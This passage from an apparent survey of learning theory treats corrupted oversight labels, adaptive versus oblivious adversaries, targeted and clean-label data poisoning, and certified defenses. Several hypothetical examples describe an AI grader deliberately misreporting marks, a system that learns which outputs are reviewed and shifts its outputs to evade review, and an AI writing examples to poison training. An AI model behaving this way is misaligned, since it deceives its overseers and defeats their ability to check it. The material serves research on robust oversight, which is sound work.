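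When the weights are known, a majority vote is enough. Suppose rules with 70% of the weight classify a piece of code as correct. The vote then also classifies it as correct, and its average error is 30%, the chance that it disagrees with a rule drawn according to the weights. The rules' average disagreement with the mark in the data is 30% if the mark is "correct" and 70% if it is "incorrect", so the vote's average error is no larger in either case. The same is true for every other question, and therefore for the whole sample.

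To find h, the algorithm starts with a single rule. In each round, it uses ERM on a reweighted sample to find the rule whose condition the current vote violates most, then gives that rule some weight in the vote. On the order of 1/ε² rounds are enough for agnostic noise.

Malicious noise needs different conditions and a softer vote. When the weight splits 60 to 40, Blanc's classifier gives the majority's answer about 69% of the time. The same classifier also achieves an error of 3η/2 under nasty noise. Blanc proves that no single algorithm is optimal for both malicious and agnostic noise. If two thirds of the marks on a heavy point are "correct", an optimal learner for malicious noise must answer "correct" at least 75% of the time, while an optimal learner for agnostic noise can do so at most 67% of the time. The malicious-noise learner is a reasonable compromise for a developer who doesn't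 know how the overseers fail, because its error is lower than the best deterministic error under malicious, nasty and agnostic noise.

### Trusted questions without labels

Under nasty noise, the adversary can remove and replace whole questions, so counting the marks that disagree with a rule can miss some of the corruption. A sample of trustworthy, unmarked questions compensates for this. Blanc proved that such a sample reduces the error to η + ε, but the algorithm in the proof finds h by brute-force search.

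Five months later, Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, replaced the search with a much faster procedure. They call the central quantity, which comes from Blanc's proof, a *corruption certificate*. For each rule c, it estimates how much of the data the adversary must have changed if c is true. Let f be a detector that flags some kind of question. The certificate is then

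Pr[c(x) ≠ y or f flags x] − Pr[f flags x],

where the first probability is over the corrupted data and the second is over the trusted questions. Suppose c disagrees with 4% of the marks, and f flags another kind of code that makes up 8% of the training data but only 5% of the trusted sample. The certificate is 4 + 8 − 5 = 7%. If c is true, the adversary must have changed about 7% of the examples or more.

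The true rule's certificate can't be much larger than the actual corruption. On clean data, the true rule agrees with every mark and f flags about the same share of both samples, so the certificate is close to zero. Each example that the adversary replaces adds at most 1/n, so after ηn replacements the certificate is at most η plus sampling error. If a hypothesis's error against every rule is within that rule's certificate, its error against the truth is therefore at most η + ε. In the example with A and B, the trusted sample shows that A should be common, so the learner can toss a coin on A as well. A and B then each contribute 5% error, for a total of 10%.

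In each round, the algorithm takes the majority vote of a weighted mix of rules as its hypothesis and builds a detector from the same mix. Blanc had shown that the vote's error exceeds the certificate by at most about ε on average over the mix. One call to ERM then picks a rule to add. Because the target changes with the detector each round, Klivans and colleagues use *online optimisation*, a family of methods for changing targets. These methods guarantee that, over many rounds, no fixed rule has much more excess error than the mixes had on average. This guarantee covers the true rule, even though the algorithm never identifies it. The final classifier answers each question with the vote from a randomly chosen round.

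"Efficient" here means the resources needed grow polynomially, but they can still be very large. The proof uses (300/ε)⁴ calls to ERM, or about 8 × 10¹⁷ for ε = 1%. A more careful proof might reduce the 300, but 1/ε⁴ alone is 100 million, and for a neural network each call would be a full training run. The method also needs on the order of d/ε² labelled examples and, ignoring a logarithmic factor, d/ε⁴ unlabelled ones.

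### Why the fewest mistakes can be hard to find

All these algorithms use ERM as an *oracle*, a subroutine whose implementation is left unspecified. For many classes, nobody knows a fast way to implement it. Angluin and Laird showed that finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest training labels is intractable in general, though they found fast methods for particular classes.

False marks can make a good linear classifier hard to find. A *linear classifier* multiplies features of an answer, such as the number of tests passed and the number of compiler warnings, by weights, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. If every mark is right and some linear classifier fits them all, fast algorithms can find it. If 500 of 10,000 marks are false, the learner also has to decide which 500 to disregard, and there are about 10⁸⁶⁰ ways to choose them. An algorithm doesn't have to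 try them all, but the problem is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known algorithm is fast on every dataset.

Methods that avoid ERM still face this difficulty. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) cites strong evidence that learning even linear classifiers from noisy data is computationally hard when the clean distribution could be anything. Fast algorithms therefore assume a well-behaved clean distribution, such as a Gaussian.

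On such distributions, polynomials of fairly low degree in the features can approximate many classes of rules. Fitting a polynomial to the marks is computationally much easier than ERM, and it works well if only the marks are corrupted. If the adversary can also plant questions, a single one with extreme feature values can ruin the fit, because polynomials grow without limit far from the origin. The 2025 algorithm prevents this by filtering the data, much as the robust mean estimators do. It finds low-degree polynomials whose average over the data is larger than the clean distribution allows, and removes the questions responsible. This gives an error of 2η + ε without an ERM oracle. The 2026 algorithm filters again in every round and reaches η + ε.

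These algorithms also become very slow when ε is small. For a single linear classifier with k features, the running time of the 2026 algorithm is roughly k to the power 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. At ε = 10%, the exponent is about 100. The result shows that corrupted questions need not reduce accuracy more than corrupted marks do, but the algorithm is too slow to train a reward model.

Ordinary training only approximates ERM, but a developer can count the trained network's mistakes on the sample. If the network makes γn more mistakes than the best rule would, the counting argument for ERM gives a bound of 2η + γ instead of 2η. Large networks can often fit every mark, including the false ones, so γ may be small. The weak point of the argument is then the step from the sample to new questions, because a class that can fit almost any set of marks has a huge VC dimension, and the theorems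 would need a similarly huge sample.

### What the learner has to know

Every upper bound in the table assumes that the true rule belongs to the class C that the learner searches. The counting argument for ERM, for example, starts from the true rule's mistakes on the sample. If the best rule in the class is wrong on a fraction α of the questions, the same argument gives a bound of α + 2η. A richer class can reduce α but requires more marks.

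A richer class is also more likely to contain a rule that reproduces the overseers' mistakes. If the reviewers share a blind spot and a rule in the class has the same one, that rule fits their marks perfectly, and ERM will choose it. If no rule in the class can separate the incorrect code they approve from other incorrect code, the learner may correctly reject the code they approved. Whether a system can outperform its overseers therefore depends on which rules the class leaves out, and nobody can list those for a large neural network.

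The learner also needs the clean distribution, or at least a trustworthy sample of unmarked questions, to reach η under nasty noise. Unmarked questions are easier to collect than marks because nobody has to judge them. A company can collect them by recording a fixed model's answers to real tasks, but the sample goes out of date each time training changes the model.

The computations of Klivans and colleagues don't use η, so the learner doesn't need to know it. The developer still needs a figure for η to make any claim about the system, and can't get one from the data. Certificates only show how much corruption there must have been if a given rule is true. If a rule in the class makes the same errors as the reviewers, the marks can look uncorrupted even when the corruption rate is 5%.

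## Does it matter whether the adversary sees the sample first?

Unlike an adversary who commits in advance, one who sees the training sample first can exploit weaknesses that the sample has by chance. If the number of possible examples is finite, a learner with enough data can reach the same accuracy against either adversary, but it may need much more data against the one who sees the sample. Neither adversary covers the case in AI training where a system's answers may affect which questions its overseers judge later.

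### The same budget, before or after the draw

Let z stand for a whole example, meaning a question with its label, and let ρ(z, z′) be the cost of changing z into z′. In the scheme of Blanc and Valiant, the adaptive adversary sees the sample z₁, …, zₙ and may turn it into any z₁′, …, zₙ′ for which

(1/n) × [ρ(z₁, z₁′) + … + ρ(zₙ, zₙ′)] ≤ 1.

The oblivious adversary replaces the distribution D with another distribution, D′, and the learner's sample then comes from D′. The replacement is within budget if there is some way of converting random draws from D into random draws from D′ at an average cost of at most 1:

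E[ρ(z, z′)] ≤ 1, with z drawn from D and z′ from D′.

If each change has cost 1/η, the adaptive adversary can change a fraction η of the sample, and the oblivious adversary can change a fraction η of the distribution. For label noise, changing a question has infinite cost, so both adversaries can change only the labels.

In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) distinguish the two adversaries by when they act. The oblivious adversary chooses a distribution D′ before the sample is drawn, while the adaptive adversary changes a clean sample after seeing it. An algorithm withstands the oblivious adversary if, for every permitted D′, it succeeds on most samples from D′. It withstands the adaptive adversary if, for most clean samples, it succeeds after every permitted change.

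They give a contrived example in which the adversary gains a great deal by seeing the sample first. Suppose an algorithm answers "yes" if the number of "correct" marks in its sample is a multiple of 100. The sample has 10,000 marks, of which 5,000 are expected to be "correct", and η is 5%. An oblivious adversary can raise the expected number to 5,500, but the actual number still varies by about 50 either way, so it is a multiple of 100 only about one time in a hundred. An adaptive adversary who counts 5,037 "correct" marks can change 37 of them, and it can do something similar with any sample.

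### Why a random subsample is enough

The algorithm in this example is easy to repair. The developer collects a million marks, lets the adversary change up to 50,000 of them, and then runs the algorithm on 10,000 chosen at random. The adversary can still control the share of "correct" marks in the pool, but the exact number in the subsample now depends on the random draw. Its chance of getting a multiple of 100 falls back to about one in a hundred.

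Blanc, Lange and colleagues conjectured that this repair always works. They proved it for additive noise, which showed that Huber contamination, malicious noise and the adaptive version of additive noise are equivalent. They also proved that *statistical-query algorithms* don't need the repair. These algorithms use only estimates of averages, such as the share of marks that disagree with a given rule, and never individual examples. In a large sample, an average is close to its value on D, so changing 5% of the sample moves it about as far as changing 5% of D. As far as Blanc, Lange and colleagues knew, the statistical-query framework covered every algorithm that had been shown to withstand adversarial noise.

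Blanc and Valiant then proved the conjecture for every cost function. Take any algorithm that uses n examples, and any yes-or-no test of its output, such as whether the resulting classifier's error is above 12%. The oblivious adversary attacks this algorithm, and the adaptive adversary attacks a version that receives m examples and runs the algorithm on a random n of them. If m is large enough, the highest probabilities of a "yes" that the two adversaries can cause differ by at most ε. (Here ε is not an excess error.) Suppose ε is 0.1 and the original algorithm keeps its error at or below 12% with probability 99% against the oblivious adversary. The subsampling version will then do so with probability at least 89% against the adaptive one.

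This can't be proved by finding, for each adaptive adversary, an oblivious one that produces the same subsamples, because some adaptive adversaries have no such counterpart. Suppose half the marks should be "correct" and the adversary may change half of all marks. An adaptive adversary can flip whichever mark is rarer in the pool, so that all the marks are the same, and are equally likely to be all "correct" or all "incorrect". Two marks drawn from the pool then always match. To produce each mark as often, an oblivious adversary would have to make both equally common, and two independent draws would then differ half the time.

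But an oblivious adversary could toss a coin to decide whether to make all the marks "correct" or all of them "incorrect". This reproduces the adaptive adversary's subsamples exactly. Blanc and Valiant show that some random choice among oblivious plans always comes close enough to the adaptive adversary. Choosing at random gives the oblivious adversary no extra power, because its chance of success is an average over the plans, and at least one plan does as well as the average.

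To find the plans, they use the *pinning lemma*, which researchers in statistical physics and computer science discovered independently. Revealing a modest number of randomly chosen examples from the corrupted pool makes small groups of the remaining examples nearly independent of each other. In the unanimous pool, one revealed mark is enough because it determines all the others. The revealed examples serve the same purpose as the coin toss. But revealing too many would describe the pool in so much detail that no oblivious adversary could produce a matching distribution within its budget, so the pool must be much larger than the revealed part.

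### How much larger the sample must be

The two requirements determine the size of the pool. Let k now be the number of forms in which the adversary may present an example, including the original. Leaving out constant factors:

1. For the subsample to be nearly independent, the number of revealed examples, r, must be about n² ln k/ε².
2. Revealing r examples can put the matching plan over budget by about n√(r ln k/m). To keep this below ε, m must be about n² r ln k/ε².
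3. Substituting the value of r gives m of order n⁴(ln k)²/ε⁴.

This is polynomial in n, which theorists usually count as efficient. Suppose an algorithm needs 1,000 marks against an oblivious adversary, and ε = 0.1. If the adversary can only flip marks, then k = 2 and m is about 10¹² × 0.48 × 10⁴, or 5 × 10¹⁵. Collecting that many marks would take about a week if everyone on Earth marked one answer per second. If the adversary can also replace each answer with any other text of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each, ln k is about 5,500 and m rises to about 3 × 10²³.

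A better proof might reduce these numbers, but not to n. Blanc and Valiant give a task for which m has to be about n², or a million in this example, even when k is 2. They also show that some dependence on ln k is unavoidable with subsampling. Other methods are unlikely to do much better in general, because Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that if any method works against the adaptive adversary with m examples, subsampling works with on the order of m² examples.

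Classifiers mostly don't need this extra data. The counting argument for ERM allows a nasty adversary to see the whole sample, so its bound of 2η holds without an enlarged pool. For the same reason, Canonne and colleagues think adaptive adversaries are unlikely to increase the amount of data that classification needs. The best guaranteed error for classifiers is η under agnostic noise and 3η/2 under nasty noise with an unknown clean distribution. These models differ both in what the adversary may change and in when it acts. The theorem shows that when the number of possible examples is finite, timing doesn't affect the error that a learner can reach with enough data, so the extra η/2 must come from the power to replace questions.

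### Tasks where seeing the sample helps

Blanc and Valiant study the task of estimating how many different items a source contains. Suppose a supplier sells programming tasks drawn at random from a bank, and a company wants to check the bank's size. In a delivery of 500 tasks, a bank of 10,000 produces about 12 repeated pairs, while a bank of a million usually produces none. An oblivious supplier, who can only remove tasks from the bank beforehand, makes repeats more common. An adaptive supplier, who sees the delivery first, can remove the dozen duplicates and make the small bank look like the large one. If the oblivious supplier may remove half the bank and the adaptive supplier half the delivery, the company needs about √N draws against the first and about N against the second, where N is the number of tasks in the bank.

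In *Gaussian mean testing*, the data have p coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the learner must decide whether their true mean is zero or at least a distance α from zero. Canonne and colleagues proved that when p is very large, the learner needs about pη³/α⁴ examples against an oblivious adversary and about pη²/α⁴ against an adaptive one. With p = 10¹², η = 1% and α = 0.1, the learner needs about 10¹⁰ examples in the oblivious case and 10¹² in the adaptive case, ignoring constants and logarithms. The average of a clean sample always differs slightly from the true mean by chance. An adversary who sees the sample knows the direction of this error and can add points that exaggerate or cancel it. An oblivious adversary has to guess the direction, and in so many dimensions the guess is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the error.

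The gap comes from the adaptive adversary seeing the data, since it remains even when that adversary can add points but not delete them. But the test that exploits the fact that the oblivious adversary hasn't seen the data is far too slow to run. Canonne and colleagues give evidence that fast algorithms need about pη²/α⁴ examples against either adversary.

For some problems no amount of data makes up the difference. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) study the family of distributions that Ben-David and colleagues constructed, in which a single tell-tale point reveals the distribution. An oblivious adversary that only adds data can't prevent learning there, but an adaptive one can add false tell-tale points that fit the rest of the sample, and it doesn't need to know the true distribution to do so. This is consistent with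 the equivalence theorem, because the number of possible points is unlimited and ln k is therefore infinite. Lechner and colleagues call their problem "somewhat contrived".

Other tasks show almost no gap. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) considers a learner who only has to choose between two known distributions. Apart from a constant factor, this learner needs no more data against an adaptive adversary at η = 5% than against an oblivious one at, say, 5.05%. But for certain pairs of distributions, even a slightly higher η multiplies the data needed by a large factor, and a standard test calibrated for an η slightly below the true one becomes no better than guessing as the sample grows. A developer who relies on such a test needs an upper limit for η with some margin, and may need much more data because of that margin.

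An adversary who sees the sample can do harm even when every label is correct. In *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026), the adversary looks at n clean examples and adds more questions, all correctly labelled. An overeager curator who adds to a dataset after studying it would do much the same. With clean data, the best learners have an expected error of order d/n, where d is the VC dimension. One of them relies on a test question being interchangeable with the questions in the sample, which is no longer true after the adversary's additions. Its error can then rise to 25% even when d is 1, however large n is.

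ERM is much safer, because the adversary can't make the true rule disagree with any label. Its expected error is of order d ln(n/d)/n with or without the additions. If the adversary has to choose its questions before seeing the sample, the more delicate learner achieves its optimal error again. Larsen and colleagues note that subsampling doesn't help here, because it would require far more data than the logarithmic factor that these learners save.

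### Malicious against nasty noise

Unlike a malicious adversary, a nasty one chooses which examples to replace. Blanc, Huang and colleagues show that if the learner must work for every possible clean distribution, any class of rules that a fast algorithm can learn under malicious noise can also be learned by a fast algorithm under the same rate of nasty noise.

The proof first uses the equivalence theorem to replace the nasty adversary with an oblivious one, which in effect deletes a fraction η of the clean distribution and puts bad examples in its place. A malicious adversary could have produced the same data if the clean distribution had lacked the deleted part. An algorithm that handles malicious noise on every distribution therefore handles it on this reduced distribution. If its error on the reduced distribution is e, its error on the full distribution is at most (1 − η)e + η, because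 at worst it gets the whole deleted part wrong. At η = 10%, the best deterministic error under malicious noise is 11.1%, so the bound is 0.9 × 11.1% + 10% = 20%, which equals the best possible deterministic error under nasty noise.

The argument fails for a learner designed for one known distribution, because deletion produces a distribution it wasn't designed for. Here the gap between the two adversaries can be arbitrarily large, provided that *one-way functions* exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which most cryptography depends). For any ratio, say 1,000, there is a class of rules that a fast algorithm can learn accurately under malicious noise at some rate η, while no fast algorithm gets even 51% of questions right under nasty noise at rate η/1,000.

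Roughly, the rules in this class look random to anyone without a secret key, and a small share of the questions reveals that key. A nasty adversary uses its corruption budget on exactly those questions. A malicious adversary can't remove them, and if it adds false copies, the learner sees the same question with both labels and knows that someone has tampered with it.

Many algorithms ignore this clue because a "correct" and an "incorrect" mark on the same question cancel out in their calculations. If such an algorithm tolerates malicious noise at rate η, a fast algorithm exists that tolerates nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The gap is only a factor of two because a malicious adversary can imitate each nasty replacement with two additions, one that cancels a genuine example and one that supplies the bad one.

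With unlimited computing time, the large gap disappears, because ERM reaches an error of order η against both adversaries. Nobody has shown that the gap arises for the rules that reward models learn. But a developer who has tested a training method with randomly placed bad examples can't assume that the method tolerates the same number of carefully placed ones.

### Which overseers are oblivious and which adaptive?

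A grader's standing bias is oblivious. Reviewers who always pass code with a certain security hole would do so whichever answers the company drew. An AI grader that receives 10,000 answers at once and picks 500 to misreport is adaptive. A grader who must mark each answer before seeing the next falls between the two. Blanc and Valiant show that partly adaptive adversaries, such as the malicious one, are also equivalent to oblivious ones.

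With a large enough pool and random subsampling, the scheming grader can therefore do no more damage than the worst standing bias with the same η. An oblivious adversary can still do harm, because it knows the true rule and the distribution and picks the most damaging false rule that η allows. Ordinary human biases may be milder than that, but proving that graders aren't scheming wouldn't improve the guarantee. Improving it would require a lower η or a restriction on the kinds of error graders make.

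### When a system shapes later questions

Both definitions start with n independent draws from a fixed distribution D. Reinforcement learning doesn't supply these, because training changes the answers that reviewers see next, so false marks in one batch can influence the questions in the next. The corruption budget doesn't limit this influence, because a true mark on an unusual question doesn't count against it. We could make the definitions apply again by counting every shifted question as corrupted. But if 60% of later questions were of a kind that almost never occurs in D, η would be about 60% and the guarantees would be vacuous.

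*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) examines a simple version of the problem, in which an adversary supplies items one at a time and learns after each whether it has entered the sample. For example, a company might send a random 5% of a system's outputs to careful reviewers. Each output has a score between 0 and 1, such as a measure of its style, and the system learns immediately whether that output was sent for review. If it was, the system makes every later output score higher than that one, and if it wasn't, lower.

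By the end, every reviewed output scores lower than every unreviewed one, so the reviewers see only scores below some threshold, although about 95% of the outputs lie above it. Rules of the form "the score is at least t" have a VC dimension of 1, and 1,000 ordinary random draws would estimate the share above every threshold to within about five percentage points.

A low VC dimension is therefore not enough in this setting. Alon and colleagues prove that random samples stay representative only if the class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*. This is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on even the best learner when the opponent sees each answer before choosing the next question and some rule in the class fits every true label. For thresholds on a score with 1,000 possible values, the Littlestone dimension is about 10, so a moderately larger sample is enough. If the score can take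 any value, the dimension is infinite. It is always at least as large as the VC dimension, which is already huge for a large neural network.

The feedback can also pass through training. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the current model determines the distribution of the next batch. Each new model's error then comes from chance variation in its own batch and from the effect of earlier models' errors on the data. Suppose each batch adds an error of at most e, and an error of size s in one model shifts the next model by at most qs. Over many rounds the total error is at most e + qe + q²e + …, which equals e/(1 − q) if q is below 1. That is 2e when q is 0.5 and 10e when q is 0.9. When q is 1 or more, this argument gives no limit.

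If q is below 1, repeated training approaches a stable point, which is a model that best fits the data it gives rise to. Gao and colleagues found that ordinary confidence regions, which ignore inherited errors, can miss this point much too often. Their theory assumes a loss function with a single minimum, which neural networks don't have, and batches without adversarial examples. A stable model can also be inaccurate on the original distribution. For example, a model may be stable because it has learned to give answers that its reviewers wrongly approve.

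An experiment with a language model suggests that such a loop can fail abruptly. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a model with 4 billion parameters wrote short Python programs and then trained on predicting their output. A filter checked whether each program ran and gave the same output twice, but the researchers let a fraction of the failing programs through. The reward for an answer was its agreement with the model's other answers to the same question.

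| Share of failing programs let through | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

Before training, the model's accuracy was about 14%. An existing theorem about noisy rewards on a fixed set of tasks gives no reason to expect a collapse at 40%. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, in which bad programs in the training pool change the programs the model writes next.

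The comparison with the theorem is loose, since the reward in these runs never checked an answer against the truth, and a model's answers can agree with each other most easily on an ambiguous program. When the reward did use the program's real output, removing the filter still ruined training in Python, but in a simpler language where every program has exactly one output, the model stayed near its starting accuracy. Questions without a true answer therefore explain part of the collapse. Measuring how much of the rest comes from feedback would require a run with the same leak but a fixed set of tasks.

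### Is it worth keeping the training data secret?

Hiding the sample should help the developer if seeing it helps an adversary. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) supports this for the Lasso, a statistical method that picks out the few features that matter for a prediction. It proves that attackers who know the training set can change which features the Lasso selects by adding fewer examples than attackers who know only the distribution. In some of the paper's experiments, knowing 20% of the training set gave an attacker little advantage over knowing none of it.

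Deng and colleagues distinguish keeping the sample secret from "security through obscurity", where a system is safe only while nobody knows how it works. Their attacker knows the algorithm and the distribution, and only the random draw is secret, like the key to a cipher. Blanc and Valiant draw nearly the opposite lesson from their theorem, that private data are not much more robust than public data. The Lasso illustrates their point, since Blanc, Lange and colleagues show that running it on a random subsample would let it withstand an attacker who has seen the full sample.

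The two views are compatible because secrecy reduces the amount of data needed. When marks are easy to collect, a developer can publish the pool and subsample from it. When each mark takes an expert an hour, collecting a pool of n² marks may be impractical, and secrecy is worth having as what Canonne and colleagues call a "potential (partial) defense".

A developer can hide which answers and marks it will use, even though the model knows the answers it wrote and the grader knows the marks it gave. This works only if the developer chooses at random after the marks are final and the grader can't predict the choice. In the example with the 5% review, the system could separate reviewed from unreviewed outputs only because it learned immediately which ones the reviewers had received. If the company withholds that information, the ordinary guarantees for random samples hold, but only until the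 company trains on the reviewed outputs, because the training may reveal which ones they were.

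## Does a low average error protect the decisions that matter most?

The guarantees so far limit the share of all questions that a system gets wrong. They don't limit the error on any particular kind of question, so a system can be accurate on average and still fail every time on a rare, dangerous kind of request. An adversary who knows which question will matter can do even more damage, because it can choose all its corrupted labels to change the answer to that question. Some methods can certify individual answers, but they need a very low corruption rate or strong assumptions about the true rule.

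### Errors concentrated in rare cases

Suppose a company trains a model to recognise requests it should refuse. One request in 1,000 is dangerous, and the corruption rate η is 1%. Among 10,000 labelled requests, about ten are dangerous, and the adversary may change 100 labels. It can mark all ten dangerous requests "safe" and have 90 changes left. A model that then allows every dangerous request but handles the rest correctly has an average error of 0.1%. The best general guarantee under agnostic noise is an error of η, or 1%, so this model meets the guarantee with a tenth of the allowed error.

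If one kind of question makes up a fraction p of the distribution, the error on that kind can be as high as e/p when the average error is e. To keep the error on dangerous requests below 10% by limiting the average error, the company would need an average error of at most 0.01%, which means a corruption rate of about one label in 10,000.

Random mistakes would do little harm here. At a flip rate of 1%, the chance that any of the ten labels is wrong is only about 10%. The danger comes from clustered mistakes, which are likely wherever dangerous requests are hard to recognise.

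The company can instead collect a separate set of dangerous and similar-looking requests, have experts label it, and apply the theory to that set alone. If the experts mislabel at most 2% of the set, ERM has an error of at most about 4% on such requests. But this works only for dangers the company can name in advance and find examples of.

### An adversary with one question in mind

In *instance-targeted poisoning*, the adversary sees the training sample and one test question, then corrupts the sample so that the learner gets that question wrong. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a loan applicant who tampers with a bank's training data to get one application approved. The learner doesn't know which question is the target. In this setting, the learner's error is the probability that the adversary could make it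 misjudge a randomly drawn question. The adversary has its full budget for each question, so it may corrupt the data differently each time.

If some rule in the class is always right, the lowest error a learner can guarantee against targeted corruption is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension. Without targeting, it is of order η.

The factor d comes from questions whose answers are unrelated. A class with d = 100 can label some set of 100 questions in every possible way, so knowing the answer to one of them doesn't help predict the others. Let η be 0.1%, and suppose 99 of the questions each make up just under 0.1% of the distribution, while the remaining one makes up the rest. The adversary can then delete every copy of one rare question. If it doesn't know which question the learner will face, its deletion affects only about 0.1% of the distribution. An adversary that does know can delete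 that question whenever it is one of the rare ones. The learner then has to guess and is wrong half the time, and since the rare questions together make up nearly 10% of the distribution, its error is nearly 5%. ERM's bound for average error at the same corruption rate is 0.2%.

Hanneke and colleagues match this rate with a learner that trains models on separate parts of the data and takes a majority vote. With a million examples and η = 0.1%, the adversary can change 1,000 of them. The learner divides the data into about 7,000 parts of 143 examples each. The changes can affect at most 1,000 of the models, so the vote is wrong only if about 2,500 of the other models are also wrong. A good learner with m clean examples has an error of about d/m. Here m is about 1/(7η), so the error is about 7dη, and the chance that about 2,500 such models are wrong at once is of the same order.

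At d = 100 the constant factors matter a lot, because 7dη is already 70%. Models trained on 143 examples can't reliably learn such a rich class, and the proof gives no useful bound. Hanneke and colleagues didn't try to find the best constants, so the 10% figure is only an order of magnitude and should not be read as a guarantee.

More data increases the number of parts but not their size, so the error doesn't shrink. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody showed in 2021 that the error approaches zero as the data grow only if η also approaches zero. This happens, for example, if the adversary can change only a fixed number t of examples, however many the company collects. Then η is t/n, and the error is of order dt/n.

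For a class as rich as a large neural network, the bound is useless. It reaches 100% when η is 1/d, so if d is a billion, the bound is informative only when fewer than one label in a billion is false. One false label in a million is 1,000 times too many. This doesn't prove that targeted attacks on real networks usually succeed, because the lower bound uses a distribution in which some questions are entirely unrelated. Real programming tasks have a lot in common, so a network can use what it learned from one to judge another.

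### When no rule is always right

When reviewers give different marks to identical code, no rule can match every mark. Theorists therefore measure how much worse the learner does than the best rule in the class.

Suppose half the marks on a piece of code are "correct", and the learner has to predict the next one. The best possible error is 50%. As the share of "correct" marks in the training data rises, a deterministic learner must at some point switch its answer from "incorrect" to "correct". If the true share is close to that point, an adversary who knows the next mark can change a few training marks and make the learner wrong almost every time.

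A randomised learner can switch answers gradually, with its chance of answering "correct" rising from 0 to 1 as the share of "correct" marks rises across a window of width w around one half. An adversary who shifts the share by η can then change this chance by η/w. A wider window weakens the attack but makes the learner give the less common answer more often, which adds error of up to order w. The two sources of error balance when w is √η, so the extra error is of order √η.

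If there are d such pieces of code, each has only about n/d marks. An adversary who uses all ηn changes on one of them can alter a fraction dη of its marks, so the extra error rises to order √(dη). Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that this is the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors, and that more data can't improve it. At d = 100 and η = 0.1%, √(dη) is about 32%, compared with 10% for dη. Honest disagreement among overseers therefore makes targeted attacks much more powerful.

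The learner that achieves this rate picks a rule at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the number of mistakes the rule makes on the sample. The method resembles one from *differential privacy*, a field that studies ways to limit how much any one person's data can affect a result. A modified version keeps the same guarantee even if the adversary sees the learner's random numbers.

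### Attacks that use only correct labels

An attacker can target specific inputs without using false labels. *Robust learning under clean-label attack* (Blum, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who can only add correctly labelled examples. ERM's average error stays low under this attack, but the attacker can choose where the remaining errors fall.

Suppose each answer has a score between 0 and 1, and a rule accepts the answers whose scores lie in some interval. No answer is actually acceptable, so all 10,000 training answers are labeled "incorrect". One version of ERM picks the longest interval that contains no training answer. If the scores are drawn uniformly at random, that interval covers about 0.1% of the scale, so the learner wrongly accepts about 0.1% of new answers.

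To get a target answer accepted, an attacker adds other answers, each correctly marked "incorrect", in all the other gaps until the gap around the target is the longest. The learner then accepts the target. This works for any new answer, so every question is open to attack despite the tiny average error. The attack even lowers the average error, to about 0.02%, because the gap around the target is usually much narrower than the original longest gap.

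Another version of ERM picks the shortest interval that fits the marks, which here is the empty one, and the attack has no effect on it. Both versions make no mistakes on the sample, but they differ in how they choose among rules that fit equally well. In a neural network that choice is a by-product of training, so a developer can't easily tell which version the network resembles.

For linear classifiers with two or more features, Blum and colleagues prove that no learner can resist these attacks if questions may lie arbitrarily close to the boundary between the two labels. If there is a gap around the boundary, learning is possible, but the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. An attacker who can add only t examples is easier to resist. The learner then needs on the order of dt/ε examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, to keep the attackable share of questions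 below ε. For d = 100, t = 10 and ε = 1%, that is about 100,000 examples.

The harm comes mainly from the adversary knowing the test question. When the adversary doesn't know it, as in the attack that Larsen and colleagues study, ERM's error stays on the order of 0.09% for d = 100 and a million clean examples. Learners that take a majority vote of rules fitted to large, overlapping subsets can do better on clean data, with an error of about 0.01%, but the adversary can remove that advantage by adding a constant number of questions.

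Checking the labels can't reveal either kind of attack, because every label is correct. In oversight, the attacker could be an AI system that writes training examples for honest reviewers to label.

### Certificates from splitting and voting

The splitting-and-voting method can also show how secure an individual answer is. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) adapts the method to neural networks. It uses a fixed formula to assign each example to a part by its content, so adding or removing one example doesn't move any other. A separate model trains on each part, and the most common answer becomes the final answer.

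Suppose 1,000 models vote 700 to 300. Adding or deleting an example affects only one part of the training data, so it can change at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 400 by at most two. The answer therefore withstands about 200 such changes, and this number is its *certificate*. Replacing an example can count as two changes, because the old version leaves one part and the new version may enter another. Changing a label counts as only one change if the formula that assigns examples to parts ignores labels.

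The certificate doesn't depend on the VC dimension, the distribution or what the adversary knows. Levine and Feizi tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and certified at least half the test images against more than 600 false labels, or 1% of the training set, while keeping accuracy above 93%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they certified at least half against more than 300 false labels, but against only nine added or deleted images. Defending against false labels is easier because every model can train on all the images while using only the labels from its own part of the training set.

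A certificate can't exceed half the number of parts, so the developer needs at least 2ηn parts to withstand ηn false labels. Each part then contains at most 1/(2η) examples, which is 500 at η = 0.1%, 50 at 1% and ten at 5%. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no method can do much better, because if a task takes m clean examples to learn, a training set of n can withstand only on the order of n/m bad ones.

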